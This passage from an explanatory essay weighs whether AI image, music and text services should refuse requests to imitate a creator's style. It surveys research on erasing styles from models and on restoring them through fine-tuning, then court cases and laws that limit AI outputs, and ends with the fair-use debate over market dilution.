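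If the damage were spread evenly, each group of eight concepts would receive a third of it. Erasing an artist's style came close to that, with 34.5% of the damage in the closely related group and 32.5% in the distant group. Erasing an object was less even, with 39.4% in the closely related group and 29.4% in the distant group. The difference between styles and objects was clearer among the eight worst-affected concepts, of which 37% were close to the target when a style was erased and 46.5% when an object was erased. A second way of measuring style gave similar results.

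These figures measure where the damage occurs, not its total amount, so they don't show that erasing a style does more harm overall. They do complicate the usual remedy, which is to give the software a list of similar concepts to preserve, such as other dog breeds when erasing corgis. If a developer erases an illustrator's style and checks only similar illustrators, it could miss much of the damage.

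Removing several related concepts at once can do far more harm. Shi and colleagues erased ten dog breeds from a model. After erasure with an older method, MACE, a classifier recognised the remaining breeds in only 1.5% of pictures. With NLCE, it recognised them in 92%, but it also still recognised the erased breeds in 27% of their pictures. Removing all of a publisher's fantasy illustrators might cause a similar problem, since they share many subjects and techniques.

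### CAPE

Zhang and colleagues propose suppressing a style only when someone requests it, leaving the model unaltered for other requests. Their method, CAPE, finds the style by comparing three prompts. If the request is for a harbour in the style of Van Gogh, the other two prompts could be a forest in the style of Van Gogh and a harbour in the style of Monet. The two Van Gogh prompts should have mostly his style in common, and the two harbour prompts mostly the subject.

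CAPE looks for directions u in the model's internal numbers that give a high value for:

uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

A is the requested picture, P the one with the same style and N the one with the same subject. Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how the numbers for two pictures vary together. The top of the fraction rewards directions that the two Van Gogh pictures share. The bottom penalises directions that the two harbours share, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

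The software keeps the 15 best directions and subtracts part of them while the model generates the picture. It subtracts more in patches that respond strongly to the style, such as a swirling sky, and less elsewhere. This barely slows generation.

Zhang and colleagues compared CAPE with seven other methods on seven artists, with three prompts per artist and five pictures per prompt. CAPE changed textures and brushwork the most. It also kept 97.5% of the requested objects recognisable, just ahead of MACE at 97.3%. But ESD and MACE both changed the pictures more than CAPE did as measured by CSD, Somepalli and colleagues' style measure, and weakened the match with the artist's name more as measured by CLIP. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods can also do well on those scores by changing the whole picture. That is plausible, but the comparison still has no clear winner.

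Zhang and colleagues' own tests also raise doubts about whether CAPE finds the style. When they replaced the 15 chosen directions with random ones, the CLIP score for the artist's style still fell by 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the real method, so much of the drop may come from disturbing the picture in general. When they removed the penalty for shared subjects, the score fell by 2.6 points, almost the same as with the penalty. They acknowledge that style and content overlap heavily inside the model, since Van Gogh and Monet would paint apples with different shapes as well as different brushstrokes.

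CAPE suppressed Van Gogh's style in example pictures whose prompts described it without naming him, where deleting his name from the prompt had no effect. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a handful of pictures in the style of one of the most recognisable painters. CAPE also had to be given Van Gogh as the target, which a real service would have to work out from the description.

Zhang and colleagues say that CAPE may have more trouble with artists whose style depends on distorted figures or unusual compositions. Many cartoonists are recognisable mainly by how they draw a nose or a pair of hands, so this limitation could exclude many of the people who want protection.

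### Removing a hundred artists at once

A duty to remove styles would probably cover far more than one artist per model. *SELECT* took 200 artists, erased 100 of them from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to keep the other 100. It combined MACE with its own method for choosing anchors, then used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the artists' styles.

Both groups scored between 29 and 30 on the original model. After erasure, the erased group scored 21.8 and the kept group 28.1. Using "art" as the anchor for everybody gave 22.5 and 28.2, so choosing anchors carefully removed slightly more and kept slightly less. It also made ordinary pictures worse, with an error score of 13.5 compared with 9.9.

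The model could have lost much of its ability to imitate some of the 100 kept artists, even though their average score fell by only one point. In a matching test in the same paper, the researchers erased one group of celebrities and kept another. The kept celebrities' CLIP score fell by only 0.8 points, from 35.7 to 34.9, yet a face recogniser identified them in 77% of the pictures, down from 93%. It identified the erased celebrities in 1.6% of pictures, down from 94%.

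A hundred artists is also a small number compared with the 4,000 names in Midjourney's style dictionary. *SELECT* chooses an anchor for each artist separately, so one artist's anchor could be another artist who is also being removed. The researchers say they would need to choose all the anchors together to avoid such conflicts, which they leave to future work.

### Adding a style with a few pictures

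Even if a developer removed an illustrator's style completely, someone with the model's weights could add it back. In August 2022, Google researchers announced DreamBooth, a way to fine-tune an image model on as few as three to five pictures of a person, object or style. The user pairs the pictures with a word or phrase, and the model learns to reproduce what they have in common when a prompt includes that text. Google withheld the code because of the risk of misuse, but an engineer at Amazon's cloud business published a working version for Stable Diffusion 11 days later.

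Baio then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 photographs of himself in about 20 minutes, for about 40 cents. The model that had failed to draw him could now show him as a Viking or a Greek statue.

Hollie Mengert, the illustrator in Sobel's test case, found out about the model of her style when friends and fans sent her a link to Reddit. Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada, had made it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 32 of her pictures, which took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Kalu wanted to make comics and first learned of Mengert's work while helping another user try to imitate it. He released the model for anyone to use, with "holliemengert artstyle" as the phrase that produced the style.

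Mengert told Baio that she found it invasive and would have refused if Kalu had asked. She couldn't have given permission for some of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned them. She thought the model copied her brush textures and colours but not the expressive characters that get her hired. She was most bothered by having her name on it.

When Kalu heard this, he renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion" and added a note that Mengert was not involved. He had used her name because he didn't want to hide her influence, and he said it was too late to change the phrase in the prompts. The new title met part of her objection and made the model harder to find by searching a download site for her name, but the model could still imitate her. Two days later, Kalu released another model trained on 40 pictures by the comic artist James Daly III.

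Mengert's case dates from 2022, and nothing since has made fine-tuning an open-weight model harder. Still, if a style has been removed, anyone who wants it has to deliberately collect the creator's pictures. Removal doesn't settle whether the law should also hold open-weight developers responsible for what others add later.

Some artists try to protect their pictures before anyone can train on them. Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to a picture that people barely notice but that cause a model to learn a different style from it. Its developers have always warned that it is not a permanent solution. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that they could defeat Glaze and similar tools, and in 2025 other researchers announced another way to do so. Glaze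 may still deter someone who isn't very determined, but it doesn't protect pictures that were already online without it, and artists can't count on it to work against future models.

### Removing an author from a language model

Researchers usually try to remove material from a language model through unlearning. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a version of Meta's Llama 2 by fine-tuning it to continue passages with generic wording in place of names and terms J.K. Rowling had invented. Afterward, the model mostly stopped completing prompts about the characters and plot with details from the books. The tests measured recall of the books, but not whether the model could still write a new story that sounded like Rowling.

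Scharrenberg and Sun's experiment with Dutch authors came closer to testing style. Their model's scores for style and voice fell sharply after unlearning, but the model had mostly been copying, so any method that stopped the copying would have lowered those scores. We can infer little from the experiment about how unlearning would affect a large model that has learned an author's habits well enough to write something new.

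A developer can list the sentences in a novel and check whether the model still produces them, but there is no such list for Stephen King's style, which the model could also have picked up from reviews, fan fiction and the many horror writers he influenced. Training the model to avoid what it learned from all these sources could easily make it worse at horror in general. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, a user could still paste in a few pages of King and ask for more in the same voice.

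## When the law already requires limits on outputs

Courts, contracts and statutes force some AI services to limit what their models produce, nearly always to prevent copies of particular works, recognisable characters, or imitations of real people's voices and faces. As of December 2026, no country appears to require AI services to refuse a request merely because it asks for a creator's style.

### A court-ordered filter in China

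In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI image service to stop its users from generating images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* calls this the country's first case about infringing AI outputs. A company with a Chinese licence for the character had sued after finding that the service, called Tab in the judgment, could generate images of him. Users only had to include "Ultraman" in a prompt, as Ma, Xu and Wu explain in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026).

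The court found that the pictures infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt Ultraman. It awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and told Tab to take further measures, such as keyword filtering, so that normal use of Ultraman-related prompts would not produce pictures substantially similar to the protected ones. Tab had already blocked the word "Ultraman", but the name of one particular Ultraman, Tiga, still produced pictures of him.

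The court therefore judged the filter by its results. A longer blocklist could satisfy the order, but only if it stopped ordinary users from generating images of Ultraman. The words "in the normal way" presumably mean that Tab is not responsible if someone works hard to find a prompt that gets past the filter. The wording leaves unclear whether Tab must also block prompts that describe a giant in a red and silver suit without naming him.

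The licensee also wanted Ultraman's pictures removed from the data behind the service. The court declined to order that, the NYS Science & Technology Law Center reports. Tab had in any case used another company's model instead of training its own. Mondaq's *Guangzhou Court Makes Landmark Decision on AIGC Copyright Infringement* lists warning notices, a proper complaints channel and removal from the training database among the steps providers should now take. The court did not require the last of these from Tab. The judgment has taken legal effect, but it doesn't bind other Chinese courts as a precedent would in England or the United States.

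A second Ultraman case concerned a platform where people made and shared their own fine-tuned models. According to Hogan Lovells, the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted that the platform had not created or distributed the infringing pictures itself. The court still held it liable for contributing to its users' infringement, because the platform had not taken reasonable preventive measures. A higher court upheld the decision.

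That ruling matters for the add-on files that let people restore a missing style to an open-weight model. A Chinese site that hosts an Ultraman file now has a strong reason to find and remove it. The Ultraman cases do not settle whether a site must also remove a file that imitates Hollie Mengert's brushwork, because both involved a recognisable character that copyright protects.

### The Munich judgments

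GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, has won two cases against AI companies in the Munich regional court. In the first, ChatGPT had responded to simple requests by reproducing large parts of lyrics by nine well-known German authors word for word.

In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court accepted that memorisation could be proved by comparing the original text with the model's response to a simple prompt. It also held that memorisation itself is copying, because the song lyrics at issue were fixed in the model and a prompt could make them visible, even if nobody could read them there. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a summary of the decision. The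 case is now before Munich's higher regional court.

One of GEMA's claims was closer to style. GEMA argued that ChatGPT violated the original authors' personality rights by sometimes attributing altered lyrics to them. The court dismissed that claim, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports. Many artists make a similar complaint when AI-generated pictures circulate under their names. But the lyrics were altered copies of real songs, so the ruling doesn't show how the court would treat a new song sold as a named writer's work.

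The second judgment, on 31 July 2026, went further. GEMA sued the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA prompted Suno with each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. It entered each prompt between four and 176 times and documented the results most like the original. The dispute concerned only the music, so the lyrics in the prompt were not themselves the infringement.

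Suno said GEMA had caused the copying by writing prompts designed to produce it. The court held Suno responsible, not its users, because Suno had chosen the training data and designed the model, and GEMA's prompts had not specified the music. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* expects responsibility to be a central issue if Suno appeals. Suno has a reasonable argument, since a song's full lyrics are a strong hint about which tune should go with them.

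According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), the judges rejected one of GEMA's claims because a user who needs 176 attempts to get a song can't really get it whenever they choose. They found infringement under a broader right instead. Under this reasoning, a provider can be liable for outputs that most users would never see. The judges also held that a recognisable adaptation infringes, so Suno can't avoid liability by changing a few notes.

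LG München I (2026) set fines of up to €250,000 for each breach of its order, which covers only the six songs. The order does not stop Suno from making new Eurodisco that sounds like Boney M., the group that recorded "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", as long as the result isn't recognisably one of the six.

An output filter alone would not satisfy the injunction, because it would not remove the copies inside the model, which the injunction also covers (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026). Suno would have to remove the songs from the model, keep that model off German servers, or buy a licence, as GEMA wants.

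The judgment is not final. Suno told reporters that the court had misunderstood its technology and that the company was considering an appeal, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*.

### Advice to the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering its first case on generative AI, and its ruling could affect both Munich judgments. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because the Gemini chatbot used its news articles to answer questions. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, published an opinion on when the publisher should win.

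Advocate General Szpunar thinks a chatbot's answer can infringe if it reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. An answer that only relates the facts would not infringe. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the provider would be liable if such reuse is inherent in its business model or if it has not put suitable, credible and effective countermeasures in place.

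If the judges agree, providers in the EU will have a strong incentive to filter even without a court order. The standard resembles the Chinese duty of care, and both depend on what counts as an effective measure. A filter that catches long runs of matching words would probably count as effective for news articles, but nobody has built an equally dependable filter for recognising an illustrator's style.

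The opinion doesn't bind the court, which will rule later. It also concerns a special right for press publishers and a chatbot that looks up articles as it answers, so the court may not apply the same reasoning to an image generated without looking anything up. Szpunar separately advised that EU law generally allows companies to train language models on protected works. If that view prevails, creators will have to rely more on the rules about outputs. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) cautioned that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences.

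### Blocked prompts in Getty v Stability AI

Britain has no ruling on when an image model's outputs infringe copyright, partly because Stability AI blocked the prompts at issue. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability in London over Stable Diffusion, and one claim concerned pictures the model produced from specific prompts. Getty dropped that claim during the 2025 trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Bristows' *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Getty suggested the filters had largely met its concerns.

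Getty may have had other reasons for dropping the claims. Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI* points out that by the time the trial began, Getty was relying on only 13 example works, and the two sides still disagreed about who owned the rights in them. In a letter to the court, Getty attributed the decision to the oral evidence. When the judge, Joanna Smith, dismissed the abandoned claims in December 2025, she had the order record that Getty had dropped them so that nobody could later suggest that the court had decided them (Smith, 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*).

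Stability responded to an expensive legal claim at little cost by blocking a few prompts, but this did much less for everyone else. Another prompt might produce the same picture, and Stability can't block prompts for people who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

Getty took a different copyright claim to judgment, arguing that the model itself was an "infringing copy". Smith rejected this because the weights do not store Getty's pictures. The Munich judges took a very different view of Suno's model. Smith allowed Getty to appeal, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal can't settle when outputs infringe, because Getty no longer has a claim about them.

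Getty also won on some trade mark points because of its watermarks, and Smith refused Stability permission to appeal those points. Image services therefore have a reason to keep other companies' marks out of their pictures, however the copyright questions are resolved.

### Hollywood against Midjourney

Disney and Universal want an American court to make Midjourney install safeguards. They sued in June 2025, and the court later joined their case with a similar one by Warner Bros. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) quotes one of their example prompts, "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". The combined case also involves characters such as Superman, Scooby-Doo and Bart Simpson (The Art Newspaper, 2026).

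Disney and Universal point out in their complaint that Midjourney already blocks some violent and sexual pictures, and argue that it could block characters too. They asked for an order barring Midjourney from offering its image and video services without copyright protection measures. Such an order would be much broader than the one in Guangzhou, since Disney alone owns thousands of characters. It still wouldn't cover a new animal hero drawn in a Disney-like style.

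The court may hear detailed evidence on how well such measures work. It rejected most of Midjourney's request that the studios disclose their own use of AI. But it allowed limited questions about market harm, technological safeguards and the order the studios are seeking, according to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*.

The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* has weakened part of the studios' case. Record companies argued that an internet provider should pay for its subscribers' piracy because it knew about the piracy and kept serving them. The court held that the provider was liable only if it had encouraged the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it, so knowledge alone was not enough.

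In July, Midjourney relied on that decision when it asked the judge to throw out the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement, arguing that there was no evidence it had encouraged them to infringe. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) and MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) both report this. Even if the judge agrees, the studios can still argue that Midjourney makes the copies itself.

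Countries differ significantly on when a platform is liable for what its users do. A Hangzhou court held a platform liable because it had failed to take precautions, and Szpunar would apply a similar rule in the EU. After *Cox*, an American company probably isn't liable for its users' infringement merely because it failed to install a filter. Much will depend on whether judges think Midjourney or the person typing "Chewbacca" makes the picture.

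American developers have another reason to filter. When a federal judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, meaning that it needed no permission, he noted that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. He said the case would have been different if they had. The Munich court cited that remark against Suno when it applied American law to training that took place in the United States. The Copyright Office similarly said in its 2025 report on training that effective limits on a model's ability to output protected material help the developer's fair use defence.

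Anthropic later settled the rest of that case, which concerned pirated copies, for about $3,000 a book. The settlement covered past conduct and did not release claims over infringing outputs, so the company could still face those claims. None of this gives a developer a reason to refuse a new story in Stephen King's style, unless courts start treating such stories as evidence against fair use.

### The artists' case

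*Andersen v. Stability AI*, the American lawsuit that Greg Rutkowski joined, comes closer to addressing the imitation of style than any other case described here. The artists claim that several companies infringed copyright by training image models on their pictures. Some of the artists also make two claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act.

In the first claim, for false endorsement, the artists say Midjourney's promotion of its style dictionary suggested that they approved of the service. The second concerns trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognize who made a product. The artists describe theirs in terms very close to a definition of style, as a set of recurring visual elements and techniques whose combination is distinctive to each of them.

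In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed both claims to go ahead, along with the main copyright claims, without finding that they were true. To win on trade dress, an artist would have to prove that buyers recognise the look as theirs, that it serves no practical function, and that Midjourney's use of it is likely to confuse people. An illustrator with a varied portfolio might fail on the first point, and a user who knows that a machine drew the image is not confused.

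Still, a win could give a company a legal reason to limit some style imitation, at least where it has advertised the artist's name. The easiest way to reduce the legal risk would be to stop advertising artists' names, which would not require the company to refuse any prompts. Midjourney did this when it removed its advice to invoke artists.

### Anthropic's agreement on song lyrics

Anthropic has accepted a binding limit on Claude's outputs without a court ruling that it broke the law. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued it in October 2023 over lyrics. In one of their examples, Claude copied from Don McLean's "American Pie" when asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, though the request mentioned neither McLean nor his song.

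The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply until the court decided the case. Anthropic had already added guardrails against reproducing lyrics, and the two sides agreed on what the company would do with those guardrails. A judge approved the agreement in January 2025.

Anthropic has to keep the guardrails on its existing models and apply similar ones to new models. It may change how the guardrails work as long as it doesn't make them materially less effective. If the publishers find that Claude is still producing their lyrics, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate. Anthropic must then either explain how and when it will fix the problem or state that it does not intend to, in which case the publishers can go back to the judge.

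The agreement covers lyrics the publishers own or control, including partial copies and adaptations, but not a new song in McLean's style that uses none of his words. It also did not resolve the dispute over training, and in March 2025 the judge refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics.

This arrangement is more practical than a rule requiring perfect results. The publishers know which songs they own and can test Claude themselves, and Anthropic can replace a filter with a better one without asking a judge. A similar arrangement for style would be harder to write. The publishers can show that a line comes from "American Pie", but a complaint that a song sounds too much like McLean would start an argument about what that means.

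### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to help show they meet this and other requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the copyright chapter does not bind either company.

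In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms. If they release a model under an open-source licence, they can instead warn users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited.

The commitment applies whether the company runs the model in its own product or supplies it to others. A signatory therefore can't put safeguards only in its own app and sell an unprotected model.

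But the wording doesn't cover style, because it applies only to outputs that reproduce training content in a way that infringes copyright. It normally wouldn't apply to a new picture of a lighthouse in an illustrator's palette and line, but it might well apply to a picture of Mario in a new pose, even if the user only asked for a video game plumber.

Following the code does not protect a company from being sued either. Suno argued in a Munich court that complying with the AI Act also satisfied copyright law. The court rejected this, citing the code's statement that adhering to it does not amount to complying with copyright law.

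### Names, voices and faces

Laws that protect a person's identity are the most direct limits on imitation, because they don't require proof that a work was copied. In 1988, an American appeals court ruled for the singer Bette Midler against Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. Ford had permission to use the song, and the recording was new, but the court decided that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful.

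Newer laws and proposals extend this protection to software and to people who aren't famous.

| Measure | Status | What it covers | Where makers of AI tools stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | A person's name, photograph, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice | Liable if the tool's primary purpose or function is to make unauthorised replicas |
| NO FAKES Act | US federal bill, reintroduced in April 2025 | Highly realistic replicas of a person's voice or visual likeness | Liable if they primarily designed the tool to replicate specific people without permission |
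| Denmark's proposal | Government draft from 2025 to amend the copyright act | Realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice, and of artists' performances | Mainly aimed at people who share the imitation |

Neither American measure would force a general music generator to refuse every request to imitate a singer's sound. Suno can make a lullaby or an advertising jingle, so replicating Taylor Swift is not its primary purpose. A website that offers only cloned celebrity voices faces a much greater legal risk. A company could still be liable in some cases for a particular recording it makes or sells, so general services have a reason to block requests for famous voices.

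These measures also treat voice and style differently, which users may not notice. A song can have a singer's phrasing, favourite chords and lyrical habits but a voice that nobody would mistake for theirs. The Tennessee law would not cover that song, because it covers a sound that people can readily identify as a particular individual. It protects illustrators and novelists even less, since their work usually contains neither their face nor their voice.

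New York law requires written consent before a business uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. In 2025, a federal judge in New York let two voice actors proceed with claims under that law against Lovo, which they accused of selling clones of their voices.

The lawsuit over Grammarly's Expert Review tests how far the law protects names. The tool presented its suggestions as inspired by well-known writers and scholars who had not agreed to take part. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin filed the class action against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in March 2026, and Superhuman withdrew the feature the same month.

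Angwin's claim doesn't depend on whether the advice resembled hers. Bad advice under her name could harm her more than a good imitation. The company could therefore have avoided the problem by offering the same suggestions from an unnamed "investigative editor".

The case may also not help a writer whose name comes from the user. Grammarly chose the names and put them in a paid product. When someone types "Stephen King" into a chatbot, the company hasn't advertised anything, and its software is only responding to the user's prompt. A judge could still treat the finished story as a commercial use of King's name, but that would go much further than ruling for Angwin.

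### Official positions on style

In a 2024 report, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend legal protection for a creator's style. It did not call on Congress, in that report or its 2025 report, to make AI services refuse to imitate creators.

Japanese law lets developers copy works for training if their purpose is not to enjoy the works' expression. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said that a style is an idea, so a picture that shares only a style does not infringe. But the agency added that one artist's pictures can also share creative details, and that someone who fine-tunes a model on those pictures in order to reproduce the shared details may lose the exemption.

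That reasoning could apply to a case like the 32 Mengert pictures, if a Japanese court thought they shared protected details and not just a look. The fine-tuning would then be unlawful, but services wouldn't have to refuse any prompts. The guidance doesn't bind the courts, which would have to distinguish an artist's style from her recurring expression.

In March 2026, the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for protection against unauthorised digital replicas and against AI outputs "in the style of" a creator. English law has no general right of publicity, so a singer or illustrator usually has to show that somebody misled the public into thinking they were involved. The committee wanted to close the gap this leaves for openly labelled imitations, which mislead no one. Its recommendation has no legal force unless the government takes it up and Parliament passes a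 law.

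## Arguments for and against a duty to refuse

Supporters of a legal duty to refuse have to show that it would do more good than harm. Their most concrete argument is that cheap imitation takes paid work away from the person imitated.

### When an imitation takes the work

Creative Commons opposes copyright in style but acknowledges the worry that AI imitation could take work from artists. If Stable Diffusion can paint a knight fighting a dragon in Greg Rutkowski's style, a games company has less reason to hire Rutkowski, who would charge more and take far longer. Artists may also feel that easy imitation devalues the years they spent developing a style, even if they lose no money.

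Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist, discovered in 2024 that a Pinterest account was impersonating him. Whoever ran it made AI versions of his paintings and listed them on fake profiles through Shopify, Facebook and Instagram, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Artists quitting Instagram, Facebook over AI fears* (2026). Burnham traced the account to Ho Chi Minh City but doesn't know who ran it. A duty to refuse might not have helped him. The seller was deceiving buyers, which is generally unlawful already, and could have copied his look by uploading his paintings without typing his name.

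The best evidence that AI can compete with skilled imitators comes from fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

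The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the test was based on. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI one, without knowing which was which. They chose either the better written excerpt or, with the author's original passage for reference, the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

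The table gives the odds ratio for each comparison, with the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt in brackets. A ratio above 1 favours the AI.

| Readers | AI model | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| General readers | Prompted | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
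| General readers | Fine-tuned | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than the percentages do. When readers pick the AI excerpt 74% of the time, its odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the human excerpt's odds are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing 2.8 by 0.35 gives an odds ratio of about 8. The percentages for the prompted models are calculated from their odds ratios by reversing these steps, while the study reports the other percentages directly.

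Fine-tuning still made a very large difference. The trained writers strongly preferred human work to the prompted models' excerpts, but preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to human work. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. How much an author had published made no clear difference to the results, so a novelist with a few books may be about as exposed to imitation as a prolific one.

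Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The AI figures understate the full cost of producing a novel, because somebody would still have to plan it, join the pieces together and edit them.

Most importantly, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared AI with other imitators, not with Atwood or Rushdie. The results suggest that a publisher who wants a novel in Atwood's style could soon get one without hiring a human ghostwriter. They don't show that Atwood's readers would stop buying her books, especially if they knew a machine had written the alternative. But the models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may write well with less help.

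Two other tests had similar results. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers again switched to preferring AI writing after the model was fine-tuned. Many of the writers who learned that they had preferred the AI writing said that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it.

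Creators don't have much income to lose. In a 2023 Authors Guild survey, full-time American authors reported a median income of $10,000 from their books for the previous year, or $20,000 including related work. In January 2024, Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members about generative AI, and 26% of the illustrators who answered said they had already lost work to it.

However, that survey counted work lost to AI of any kind. An illustrator loses the commission whether a magazine replaces her with a generic AI picture or with an imitation of her style. A duty to refuse imitations would not prevent the first kind of loss, and nobody has measured how much of the lost work involves imitation.

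### Market dilution

American courts weigh four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use, including its effect on the market for the original. They have usually considered whether people would substitute the new product for the original's protected expression. Under the theory of market dilution, courts would also count competition from new works that copy no protected expression.

The theory became prominent through *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and offered too little evidence of harm. But according to Bloomberg Industry Group's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026), he also said it "can't be right" that a company may use copyrighted books to build a machine for making millions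 of competing works just because those works don't infringe.

Chhabria called this indirect substitution. Someone who buys a romance novel written by a model may not buy one written by a person. He suggested what authors would need to prove in a future case:

1. The model can produce competing books now or will be able to soon.
2. Those books compete in the same markets as the authors' own.
3. The competition reduces sales by a meaningful amount, or will as AI books multiply.
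4. The threat would be smaller if the developer could not copy the authors' books.

Other judges and officials disagree about the theory. In the same week, Judge William Alsup dismissed a similar argument against Anthropic. He compared it to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works", according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. In *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Authors Guild objected that Alsup had ruled before the authors could gather full evidence of harm. The Copyright Office had endorsed dilution a month earlier, though it admitted being in "uncharted territory".

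The US Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in September 2026, arguing in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* that Chhabria had treated training and output as a single act, and that only outputs substantially similar to the original can do the kind of harm that counts. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. The department said that, by Chhabria's logic, she should have been liable to Hemingway every time she published. The example is good, but it leaves out the speed and volume that worried Chhabria.

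By November, outside groups had filed 56 briefs in the combined litigation against OpenAI, and at least 44 discussed dilution, according to Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). American publishers warned of a flood of AI books "built on the backs of their own works". Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use, called dilution "ordinary competition".

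Legal scholars have criticised the theory too. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* calls it new and untested. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that individual rights are poorly suited to such a collective harm, but he allows that "indirect expressive substitution" might count in some circumstances.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training did not resolve the dispute. In September 2026, the court rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used material derived from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search engine, as R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) explains. But the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

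Even if the authors win, dilution is a weak reason to require refusals. Chhabria guessed that a famous author such as Agatha Christie would lose few readers, while a flood of AI books could keep the next Christie from being noticed. Those books don't need to imitate anybody, so a service could refuse every request that names a novelist and still produce thousands of romances that crowd out an unknown writer. Chakrabarty and colleagues think famous authors are more exposed than Chhabria assumed, because readers in their study liked imitations of very distinctive voices. If they are right, refusals would reduce some of the harm but would help the best-known authors most.

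### Is a machine different from a human imitator?

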